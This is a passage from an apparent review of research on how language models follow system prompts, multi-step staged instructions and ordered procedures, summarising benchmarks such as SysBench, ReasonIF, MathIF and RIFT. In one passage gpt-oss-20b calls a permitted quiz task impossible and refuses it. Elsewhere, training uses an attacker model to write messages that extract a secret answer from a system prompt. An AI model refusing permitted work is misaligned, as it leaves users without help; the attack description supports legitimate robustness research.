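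Newer models do better on related tests, though the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5-Mini scored 84% on a set of system–user conflicts used in OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* paper (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). But *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) still described current models as unsatisfactory when the system and user messages conflict in their goals rather than in format.

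### A system message over five turns

In SysBench, Qin and colleagues also report a measure that can easily exaggerate decline, the share of conversations in which a model has broken no rule so far. This share can never rise, even if the model follows every rule in later turns. For GPT-4o, in conversations whose later questions depend on earlier ones, it was 84.8% after the first turn and 68.5%, 53.1%, 43.3% and 33.7% after the next four.

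This figure cannot rise, because one violation permanently disqualifies a conversation. A model that obeyed on a steady 84.8% of turns would fall to 44% after five turns. Dividing each turn's figure by the previous one gives the success rate among conversations with no earlier violation: 81%, 78%, 82% and 78%. GPT-4o's success rate therefore fell a little after the first turn and then stayed roughly level. Conversations with no earlier violation may be the easier ones, so the rate over all conversations could have fallen further.

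Earlier mistakes seem to cause later ones. When Qin and colleagues replaced the model's previous replies with correct ones, compliance rose in conversations where later questions depended on earlier turns. Where each question stood alone, the change was about the size of random variation. Skipping the Missing stage on turn two is likely to matter more on turn three if the commuter is still asking about the same rail pass.

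The benchmark includes some ordering requirements. One sample system message tells a meeting assistant that, if the user has said hello, it should introduce itself before answering. But the benchmark scores constraints by category, such as style, role and action, so the compliance rate for ordering rules is unknown. A language model graded every reply against a handwritten checklist.

The published scores only cover models up to 2024. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests newer ones on 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns, and memory for constraints is one of the six skills it measures. GPT-5.5 came first overall among 22 model configurations, although different models led on different skills.

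### One rule in a coding agent's configuration file

Claude Code loads a programmer's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Common advice is to keep these files short, put important rules at the top and avoid contradictions between files. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested such advice in 1,650 sessions. The file included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so each appearance of the comment is due to the instruction.

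The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four things about the files:

| What varied | Levels | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Five places, top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

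None of these differences was statistically reliable. The data favour no effect of length or contradiction, but for position and number of files, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

The null result for length may be compatible with the studies of crowded prompts. Jaroslawicz and Vasileva increased the number of requirements on one piece of text, whereas McMillan mainly increased the amount of surrounding material, and most lines in a 500-line project file set no requirement for the first line of a function. If this difference explains the results, the number of rules that compete with a staged instruction in the same reply should matter more than the length of the system prompt.

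Compliance varied a good deal by task. The agent added the comment to 71% of functions when it built a new analytics page and to 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Within a session, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, compliance that started at 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. The trend also differed by task. Compliance fell steeply on the analytics page and more mildly on the sidebar, while on a third task, adding a login system, it dipped and recovered.

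In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but the agent did not abandon the rule and still complied 55% of the time afterwards. McMillan noticed this within-session pattern only during analysis and asks for an independent replication, though the pattern had the same direction on a second codebase and on Claude Opus 4.6. The rule is also very simple, since it fixes what comes first in each function but has no second stage that could be done out of order.

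### Format drift

Format drift is the gradual loss of a prescribed format over a long output or conversation. A model that breaks the format in a fifth of its replies from the beginning isn't drifting, even though it will almost certainly break the format somewhere in a long conversation. To establish drift, a tester has to measure the compliance rate at each turn, or at each point in the output, while keeping the number of rules constant.

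Several well-known results fail the second condition. Kutomanov describes two benchmarks from 2024, MMMT-IF and Multi-IF, in which compliance fell as conversations went on. In MMMT-IF, the average score across three models fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. But both benchmarks add requirements along the way, which makes later turns harder regardless of length.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models followed constraints in simulated conversations of 50 turns. The constraints came from real chats and included a ban on pronouns. With one constraint, set in the first turn and never changed, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when up to three were introduced one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier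 conditions and 40% in the hardest.

Lost text explains part of this. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software discarded the oldest turns, which could include the only statement of the constraint, whereas a system prompt normally stays in place. But Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed condition in which users kept adding and replacing constraints, so every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by 27%, so lost text can't be the whole cause. A language model graded the replies, and in a check it correctly recognised 98.8% of violations and 88.3% of compliant replies.

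Drift can also happen inside a single long output. LongGenBench, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, sets requirements for particular places in a text of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Departures became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens, and at 16,000 Qwen2-72B met only 24% of the requirements tied to particular places. This is one of the few results about where things appear in an output, so it is more relevant to stages than a result about word count. The commuter's reply, at a couple of hundred tokens, should end well before this kind of drift begins, but a long research report with stages might not.

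The main evidence against a steady decline comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They define context drift as a gradual departure from behaviour that fits the user's goal, and measure it by comparing the tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn t, both models see the same conversation and assign probabilities to the next tokens. The divergence is

Dₜ = KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

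where qₜ stands for the tested model's probabilities and pₜ for the reference model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ. If drift accumulated without limit, Dₜ would keep rising. In conversations of eight to ten turns with three open-weight models, it fluctuated around a stable level instead. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as a + bDₜ. When b is negative, high divergence tends to come down again, and the expected change is zero at Dₜ = −a/b.

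That is only a limited reason to doubt that every conversation gets steadily worse. Random fluctuation tends to produce a negative b in such short series. The measure also captures any difference from GPT-4.1, including differences in phrasing when a model keeps to the format perfectly. Ten turns are also too few to rule out the losses that appeared over 50 turns in SEQUOR. Still, the SysBench figures for GPT-4o and the uneven pattern in Claude Code sessions, like Dongre and colleagues' results, suggest that compliance may drop early and then hold or even recover.

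Repeating the instruction usually helps. In MMMT-IF, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, so a large part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation. Kutomanov reports that repeating an instruction in an experiment by Mittal often brought joint compliance back to 90–100%. Dongre and colleagues inserted a reminder of the user's goal at turns four and seven, and the estimated stable level of drift for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some cases drift resumed afterwards. In SEQUOR, replacing an old constraint with a new one returned accuracy to its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell more sharply than it had at first.

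A developer can automate such reminders with software that adds the instruction to every user message. None of these experiments repeated a staged instruction, though. Unlike a reminder about capital letters, a reminder to go through all five stages may make the model start again at Restate when the commuter has already answered the question from Ready.

### Training models to put the system prompt first

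Prompting can only make use of whatever priority a model has learned to give the system prompt, so several groups have tried to strengthen that priority through training. Guo and colleagues define the intended behaviour precisely. Begin with the set of all possible replies and go through the sources in order of authority: system, developer, user, tool. If B is the set of replies still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next source's instructions, then

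new B = B ∩ C if any reply belongs to both, and otherwise B stays as it is.

A commuter who asks for a reply in French should therefore get all five stages in French. If the commuter demands a bare yes or no, the model should still give all five stages, because it can't follow both instructions and the one in the system prompt ranks higher.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to resolve conflicts between system and user messages in the reasoning trace. They took 7,192 prompts with constraints that a program can check, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user messages to contradict the system message. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using a program to reward replies that satisfied the system message. They also added a hint to the system prompt to think about how the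 two messages relate and to follow the system prompt if they conflict.

On the conflict cases of a separate benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 25.1% without a reasoning trace and 34.8% with one. The hint alone raised this to 46.5%, and training brought it to 63.5%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Safety also improved, with the success rate of one set of harmful requests falling from 64.1% to 41.3%, although the training data contained no safety examples. The trained model still failed on more than a third of the conflicts, and its training covered only things like keywords, length and letter case.

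Guo and colleagues apply a tougher version of the method to GPT-5-Mini. During training, a second model writes the contrary messages and revises them until they work, so the attacks improve as the trained model does. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and obedience in system–user conflicts rose from 84% to 95%. Obedience in conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against the older o1 in chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

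One of those tests resembles a readiness gate. The system prompt contains the answer to a maths problem, the user tries to extract it, and the model may give only hints. GPT-5-Mini withheld the answer 96% of the time before the training and 99% after it. But the model never has to release the answer in this test, whereas the commuter's model must release it after passing Ready. A model that had learned only to refuse would do well on the first task and fail the second. Guo and colleagues guard against over-refusal by including harmless requests that look forbidden and counting a refusal as a failure. The score on those requests rose from 79% to 100%.

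## Benchmarks of instructions given to reasoning models

The studies of prompts with many instructions and of long conversations scored the finished output. With a reasoning model, an instruction to reason in stages might affect the reasoning trace, the reply, both or neither. Researchers have tested compliance in both, mostly with simple rules that a program can check.

### The same rules in the trace and the reply

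Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 problems, which range from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They left out closed models such as Claude, whose developers don't release the full traces. Each problem comes with one rule about how to write the reasoning:

| Rule | Problems | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
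| Use only a given language | 52 | Throughout |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | Total length |
| Finish with a given disclaimer, word for word | 49 | The last words |
| Wrap the reasoning in JSON | 47 | The overall structure |
| Write in English, in capitals only | 43 | Every letter |
| Use no commas | 56 | Throughout |

Language-identification software checks the first rule, and short text-matching programs check the rest. A model's score is the share of its outputs that pass. A model could meet the word limit by luck. Kwon and colleagues set the limit at the 20th percentile of the trace lengths that GPT-OSS-120B produced without any rule. That model usually wrote the shortest traces of the six, so a score of 20% or less on this rule suggests that a model ignored it.

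One prompt instructed the models to format their reasoning according to the rule. The other instructed them to write out their reasoning in the reply, between a pair of tags, and to apply the rule there. The second prompt resembles the Work stage of the commuter prompt because both require the model to put an explanation in the reply and control its form.

On average, the models followed the rule in 57.3% of replies but only 15.6% of traces. Qwen3-235B had the highest score for replies, 78.7%, and scored 25.0% for traces. No model wrote a compliant trace in capitals or JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule in 75% of its replies. Because 14 of the 52 language rules required English, a model that always reasoned in English would score 27% on them. Every model scored about 27% or more on the language rules, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%.

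In one example, the prompt limits the reasoning on the sum 10 + 5 to fewer than five words. DeepSeek-R1 evidently processed the instruction, because its trace begins by stating that the user wants fewer than five words, but that statement itself breaks the limit. Kwon and colleagues also tried naming the exact tags that enclose the trace, in case the word "reasoning" was unclear, and found no significant difference on three models.

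Compliance in the trace was lower on harder problems. Across the five problem sets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its trace compliance was positive for all six models and averaged 0.78. However, each correlation rests on only five points, and adjusting for trace length reduces it to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for Qwen3-235B. Compliance in the reply also seems to fall on harder problems. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between reply and trace compliance was 69.8 points on school arithmetic but 26.2 on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, so its reply compliance must have fallen more than its trace compliance.

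When Kwon and colleagues told a model that its trace had broken the rule and asked it to try again, scores rose by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Models tended to write less on the second attempt, so they met the word limit more often, which accounted for part of the gain.

Kwon and colleagues also rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to obey the rules, then trained the model on 238 of them. Trace compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the problems fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance rose from zero to 35% for the capitals rule but reached only 9% for the JSON rule, and it fell for the word limit. Training on 715 more examples raised overall compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. The training examples used the same six types of rule as the test, so these gains may not extend to a new type, such as a list of stages.

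None of the six types is a sequence of stages, which benchmarks of multi-step procedures test directly. The disclaimer is the closest, because it requires particular words at a particular point, and GPT-OSS-20B never complied with it in the trace before the extra training. A staged instruction might still do better than 15.6%, because the capitals rule constrains every letter, whereas a stage label takes only a word or two, and models often carry out some stages, such as restating the question, in their traces anyway. A safer conclusion is that compliance in the reply, such as five correct stage labels, is poor evidence of compliance in the trace.

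### A sentence that has to come first

Chen, Mao and colleagues (*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, 2025) had the same problem while studying how the reasoning styles of open models differ. They wanted to prompt models to reason in particular ways, and first checked whether a model could put a given sentence in a given place. They told the model to begin its reasoning with "I am a large language model." and then answer a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted the sentence as being at the beginning if it appeared in the first 100 words of the reasoning trace.

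Across 198 questions, only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did this slightly more than half the time. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence about 90% of the time, but usually at the end of its trace. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B put it at the start of the reply instead, and Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere.

This is close to a test of stage order with a single stage. The scores also depend heavily on which part of the output is checked. A checker that searched the whole output for the sentence would give Phi-4-reasoning-plus about 90%, although the model mostly put the sentence in the wrong place. Anyone who saw only the replies from Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B would think the models had followed the instruction.

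The sentence is an odd way to start on a science problem, so Chen and colleagues tried others, including "I will verify my understanding of the question before proceeding to solve it." That would be a reasonable first stage, but the same failures appeared. A model that did write it would have complied only nominally unless it then verified something. Compliance also varied by subject. Magistral-Small complied more often on coding problems and less often on mathematics, while Qwen3-8B did the reverse, so a test on one subject could rank the two models wrongly.

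A trained habit may explain why instructions about the start of a reasoning trace are so hard to follow. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, October 2026) measured how traces open. With no rule in the prompt, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B gave "Okay" more than 99% of the probability for the first token. When a rule required a different opening, "Okay" still got more than 98%. The rule made compliant openings more likely, but still too unlikely to be sampled often. A "Restate" label at the start of a trace would also have to compete with "Okay".

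The same study suggests that at least one newer model does better. On eight rules about wording, language and format, GLM-5.2 averaged 50.0% compliance in its traces, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo-3.1-32B. GLM-5.2 is also far larger than the other two, which may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding in December 2026 that newer models can better control what their reasoning shows. Like ReasonIF, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (ICML 2026) reports that models follow instructions less often in their traces than in their outputs.

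### Whether reasoning makes the reply less obedient

When an instruction asks for stages "in the reply", a reasoning trace that doesn't follow them may not matter much, unless the reasoning also makes the reply follow instructions less well. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning can have this effect.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems. A third of the problems come with one rule, a third with two and a third with three, drawn from 15 rules about length, wording, format, and how the response begins or ends. Of the 23 open-weight models tested, the best was Qwen3-14B, which followed every rule in 50.7% of its responses. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-32B scored 43.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 44.1%. Compliance was much lower on harder problems, as in ReasonIF. Qwen3-14B followed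 every rule on 71% of the school arithmetic problems and 20% of the AIME problems. Adding the rules also reduced the share of its answers that were correct from 71.4% to 64.3%.

One of the 15 rules is about order: "First, repeat the request without change, then give your answer." It amounts to a two-stage instruction with a very easy first stage. Fu and colleagues report results by problem set and by number of rules, but not by individual rule, so the compliance rate for this one is unknown.

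A reasoning model may score low for reasons other than its reasoning, so Fu and colleagues compared some reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that other developers had trained them from. They used IFEval, a standard benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check. Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.4% as a chat model and 78.7% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, a reasoning model built on it, scored 58.0%. These comparisons combine two changes, since the reasoning models write a trace and have also had extra training that may have weakened behaviour they learned earlier.

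In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning affects instruction following. They had each model answer both directly and after reasoning step by step, and scored only the answer. They used IFEval's 541 prompts and ComplexBench's 1,150 harder instructions, whose parts can depend on one another. In ComplexBench, a response that fails one part also fails every part that depends on it. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The table gives the percentage of constraints satisfied, without reasoning and then with it.

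| Model | Kind of reasoning | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompted | 75.2 → 59.0 | 55.8 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | 85.6 → 77.3 | 66.8 → 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompted | 86.9 → 79.5 | 66.9 → 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 67.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in thinking mode | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Separate reasoning model | 85.2 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |

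All the large losses came from prompted reasoning. When the model had learned to write a reasoning trace, the loss was at most 1.9 points, and a difference of 0.4 on IFEval is only a handful of constraints. The study is therefore weak evidence that a trace makes a model's reply follow instructions less well. It is better evidence about staged instructions given to a model without a trace, because those also make the model write out its reasoning before it follows any other rules about the answer.

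Some evidence points the other way. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counts instruction violations by 13 models that answer business questions from retrieved documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash committed 1,202 violations with thinking off and 1,094 with it on, about 9% fewer. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest, at 660. But GPT-5 differs from the other models in much more than its reasoning, so the modest improvement within Gemini is more informative.

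Whether reasoning helps also depends on the rule. Li, Yu and colleagues read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as valid JSON, and with exacting wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It tended to hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

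Reasoning can help or hurt a model's compliance with an instruction to repeat the request before answering. In one example, the user wants a name for a fashion company and asks the model to repeat the request first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does so with thinking, but without thinking it opens with an offer to help and fails. However, Li, Yu and colleagues also include failing to repeat a prompt exactly among the errors they attribute to reasoning, so neither setting is consistently better at following this rule. In the successful example, the reply follows the required order but recommends the name "Thread", although the reasoning trace had settled on "Cipher".

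### Proposed causes and remedies

Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. In a language model, attention is a set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next. If C is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and aⱼ is the weight on token j, averaged over the parts of a layer that compute attention separately, then

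constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

They averaged this quantity over the answer's tokens in a run without reasoning and in a run with it, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference was positive in most cases, meaning the constraints got less attention after reasoning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average where reasoning had made compliance worse.

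Some drop in attention to the constraint is almost inevitable, because attention weights add up to one and any text between the prompt and the answer, even harmless text, is likely to take a share. The difference between the good and bad cases is more informative, but it is still a correlation. A model might fail to follow a constraint for some other reason that also lowers its attention to that constraint.

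Fu and colleagues propose that compliance falls with longer traces because they put the answer further from the rule. Compliance in MathIF was lower after longer traces, though harder problems also produce longer traces. To separate length from difficulty, they forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. As they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight, the share of rules it obeyed fell steadily. Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance. Different tasks may explain the disagreement, since a competition problem can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, usually far more than a short writing task.

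Training may be a third cause. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and the share of responses that obeyed every rule fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered it to 10.5%. With a small added reward for using the special tokens that mark off the reasoning, it fell only to 14.5%. None of this training rewarded the model for obeying a user's rules, so the decline isn't very surprising. This also suggests that the problem isn't inherent in reasoning, and that developers could avoid much of it by training for both correct answers and obedience to rules.

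Repeating the rule just before the answer improves compliance, as expected if distance is the problem. When Fu and colleagues repeated it at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B's instruction-following score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy on the mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This method requires writing into the trace, which most hosted models don't allow.

Li, Yu and colleagues tested four remedies, and the results varied a good deal by model:

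- Adding worked examples of corrected failures to the prompt helped some models and badly damaged others. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- Asking the model to review its draft and revise it raised IFEval scores for 11 of 14 models. Qwen2.5-7B went from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning. On ComplexBench, the review made 10 of 14 models worse.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason brought moderate gains on IFEval and improved every model on ComplexBench, although the models often chose to reason when they didn't need to.
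- Training a separate classifier to make that decision was the most consistent method. It needs a new classifier for each model, and it mostly recovered lost ground: Llama 3 8B rose from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval, still short of its 75.2% without reasoning.

The last two are of little use for a staged instruction, which is meant to make the model reason. A review is easier to adapt, since a developer could have the model check its draft against the list of stages before the commuter sees any of it. But the ComplexBench results show that reviewing can make a good draft of a complicated reply worse.

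Disabling a model's thinking mode doesn't reliably stop it from reasoning, either. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) tested six current models in October 2026. With thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. A staged instruction that puts the working before the answer therefore matches what these models already tend to do on open-ended questions. They reasoned least on yes-or-no questions. The commuter's question about the rail pass is one of these, so a premature answer may be a greater risk there.

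### What developers advise

In their prompting guides, developers have become wary of telling reasoning models how to reason. OpenAI recommended high-level guidance for its o-series models, while noting that its ordinary GPT models often did better with very precise instructions, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly says that short prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than ones full of instructions about process. Another OpenAI guide to the same model advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". OpenAI's guide for ordinary ChatGPT users makes the same exception, according to The Decoder, and suggests one or two hard rules instead of a script.

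In 2025, Anthropic similarly advised users of Claude's extended thinking to start with general instructions and add step-by-step ones only if something went wrong, because the model may find a better approach than a person could prescribe. Anthropic's *Provide detailed context and instructions*, however, recommends numbered steps. In its example, Claude is told to extract the key concepts from a chapter, turn each into a lesson plan, and then design homework. The two pieces of advice are compatible because each numbered step produces something the user wants, while the advice on extended thinking is about how the model thinks before answering. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, begins with cases where one particular model needs a different prompt, so a staged instruction that works on one model may need changes for the next.

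This advice is about getting good results and doesn't imply that a model would disobey a list of steps. It also allows many staged instructions. The maths tutor's developer has a good reason to care how the model reaches an answer, but the case for stages in the commuter prompt is less clear. The prompt's author could follow OpenAI's advice by dropping the five labels and keeping one hard rule, that the model must ask for any missing fact that could change its recommendation before it makes one. This would keep the readiness gate and leave the model free to reason as it likes, but a tester would have no labels to check and would have to judge from the content whether the model had looked for missing facts at all.

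## Benchmarks of procedures that must be carried out in order

ReasonIF and MathIF mostly test how a text looks, with rules about capitals, commas and length. Other benchmarks give a model a multi-step procedure and check whether it carries out the steps. These procedures range from sums with 95 steps to office manuals for agents, which are models that act through software tools.

### A stated arithmetic procedure

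Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts from two numbers, and each step combines two earlier values. Here is a five-step example, with the formulas put into words:

> S1 = 8, S2 = 7
>
> Step 1: add S1 and S2 to get S3
>
> Step 2: subtract S2 from S3 to get S4
>
> Step 3: subtract S2 from S4 to get S5
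>
> Step 4: subtract S2 from S4 again to get S6
>
> Step 5: add S2 and S5 to get S7
>
> Return S7

The five steps give 15, 8, 1, 1 and 8, so the correct answer is 8. The prompt tells the model to execute the steps "without skipping or reordering" and to put the result between answer tags.

The main measure is first-answer accuracy, the share of outputs whose first tagged answer is correct to three decimal places. Average accuracy across the models fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps. Over all lengths, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 60%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored under 2%. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer, so counting later answers barely changed the scores.

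A correct answer doesn't show that the model did every step. In the example, no later step uses S6, so a model could skip step 4 and still return 8. The algebra also simplifies to S7 = S1, so a model that noticed this could skip all five steps. Panda and colleagues therefore added measures of the output itself.

One of these is answer position. If the first tagged answer in output n starts at token pₙ, and the output is Lₙ tokens long, then

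answer position = average of (pₙ / Lₙ) × 100

A low value for the answer's relative position can have causes other than a premature answer. Qwen3-4B typically wrote out all the steps, gave its answer, and then continued at great length, so the answer came early only relative to the length of the whole response. Gpt-oss-120b often gave an answer with no visible steps, but gpt-oss models reason in a separate channel, so it may have done the calculation there. For stage order, counting the required steps that appear before the answer would be more useful than measuring the answer's relative position.

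The Mistral model answered the example above prematurely. It opened with 12, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 again as the result. In Jo's car wash example, the reasoning at least changed the final recommendation.

The other measure counts labels of the form "Step 1" and "Step 2". An output with fewer labels than the procedure has steps counts as under-execution. From the shortest procedures to the longest, the share of outputs with the right number of labels fell by 54 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, almost entirely because of under-execution. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell by less than three points.

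This count is crude. Mistral's reply numbers its lines without the word "Step", so the counter would find no steps in it. A correct reply from Olmo-3-7B labels the two inputs as steps 1 and 2, so it has seven labels for five steps. A model might also stop writing labels partway through a long calculation while still carrying out the steps, which would be format drift. Panda and colleagues doubt that such parsing problems explain the whole trend, because under-execution increased along with wrong and missing answers. But their prompt also contains contradictory instructions to show all intermediate steps and to output only the tagged answer. A model that gives a bare answer is following the second instruction, even though it violates the first.

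### Arithmetic slips and skipped steps

Accuracy would fall as procedures got longer even if a model never skipped a step, because each step adds a chance of error. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would finish 95% of 5-step procedures correctly, but only 38% of 95-step ones. A model with perfect arithmetic that skipped 1% of the steps would show the same decline if every step affected the answer.

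Accuracy averaged about 35 points higher on procedures that used only addition or only subtraction than on those that used only multiplication or only division. Keeping the steps in order is equally hard whatever the operation, so the gap probably comes from the arithmetic, which involved numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰ in the multiplication tasks.

Other results suggest that models have trouble keeping track of earlier values. In the simplest procedures, each step uses only the most recent values. When steps could use values from up to seven steps back, accuracy fell by about 24 points. Using the wrong earlier value is a different error from skipping a step or making an arithmetic mistake.

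Many outputs also contained no answer. The share with a tagged answer fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, that share fell by 61 points.

In one caption, Panda and colleagues attribute errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than incorrect arithmetic, but elsewhere they say only that arithmetic errors may not fully explain the decline. The program that computes their correct answers also records every intermediate value, which could help settle the question. A grader could find the first line where a model's working differs from that record and check whether the model wrote a wrong number, used a wrong input or skipped the step.

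### Finishing every step and keeping the order

*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) removed the arithmetic and varied the order directly. Its prompts contain 10 to 300 questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!, reworded as ordinary questions. Each question ends with an instruction such as "Now Answer Question Number 3". In a linear prompt, that is always the next question on the list. In a jumping prompt, the model moves a fixed distance through the list each time, wrapping around at the end, until it has answered every question. It must output only its answers, separated by commas, in the order it answered them.

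With n questions and a jump of k places, the path visits every question once if n and k have no common factor greater than 1. With five questions and a jump of two, the path is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

The table shows the average share of correct answers for six open-weight models.

| Model | One question at a time | Linear prompt | Jumping prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 55% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 80% | 52% | 9% |
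| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 75% | 40% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 18% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 67% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 56% | 27% | 2% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 72%, is in percentage points. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B's instruct version fell from 75.3% to 2.4%, which means it lost about 97% of its correct answers.

These scores depend on position, because the grader compares each answer with the question at the same position on the path. Let A, B, C, D and E be the correct answers to the five questions. On the jumping path, the right output is A, C, E, B, D. A model that ignores the jumps and writes A, B, C, D, E answers every question correctly but scores one out of five, because only A is in the right place. On a linear prompt, a model that skips the second question and writes A, C, D, E also scores one out of five, although its answers are correct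 and in the right relative order. The same score can therefore result from answering in the wrong order or from skipping a question.

Jaffe and colleagues partly allow for this by checking whether each wrong answer is the right answer to another question in the prompt. Depending on the model, 33% to 60% of the wrong answers were. On linear prompts, errors usually began when a model skipped or repeated a question, which shifted all its later answers by one place.

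On jumping prompts, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions. Models without reasoning training mostly ignored the jumps. Reasoning models more often went back to questions they had already answered, or wrongly concluded that they had finished. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b struggled to recall some jazz musicians' nicknames, called the task impossible and refused to comply.

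Reicin, one of the three researchers, tried to fix this with better prompts in an undergraduate thesis, *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (2026). Reicin compared the original prompt with three others, which told the model to plan first, gave it the full path, or had it write out the path itself. These structured prompts raised coverage, which measures whether the model attempted all the required steps, from about 21% to about 90%. Accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%.

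Completing the steps and keeping their order are different abilities. To complete a list, a model has to continue until it has covered everything, and a visible plan helps by showing how much is left. To keep the order, it also has to track where it is and which step comes next. A model can complete the list while ignoring the jumps, or follow the path for ten questions and then stop. Reicin calls the two failures largely independent, though the scores can't be fully independent because a question the model never attempts can't count as correct.

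A path the model wrote itself worked about 17% better than a supplied path in the same format. The reason is unclear, but the result suggests that a staged instruction may work better if the model first writes its own list of stages.

A staged instruction normally lists its stages in the order the model should follow, so the linear results are more relevant. The commuter prompt is also far shorter than most of these lists. Jumping prompts are closer to instructions that send the model back to an earlier stage, such as "if the check fails, return to stage 2".

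### Promised and logged behaviour

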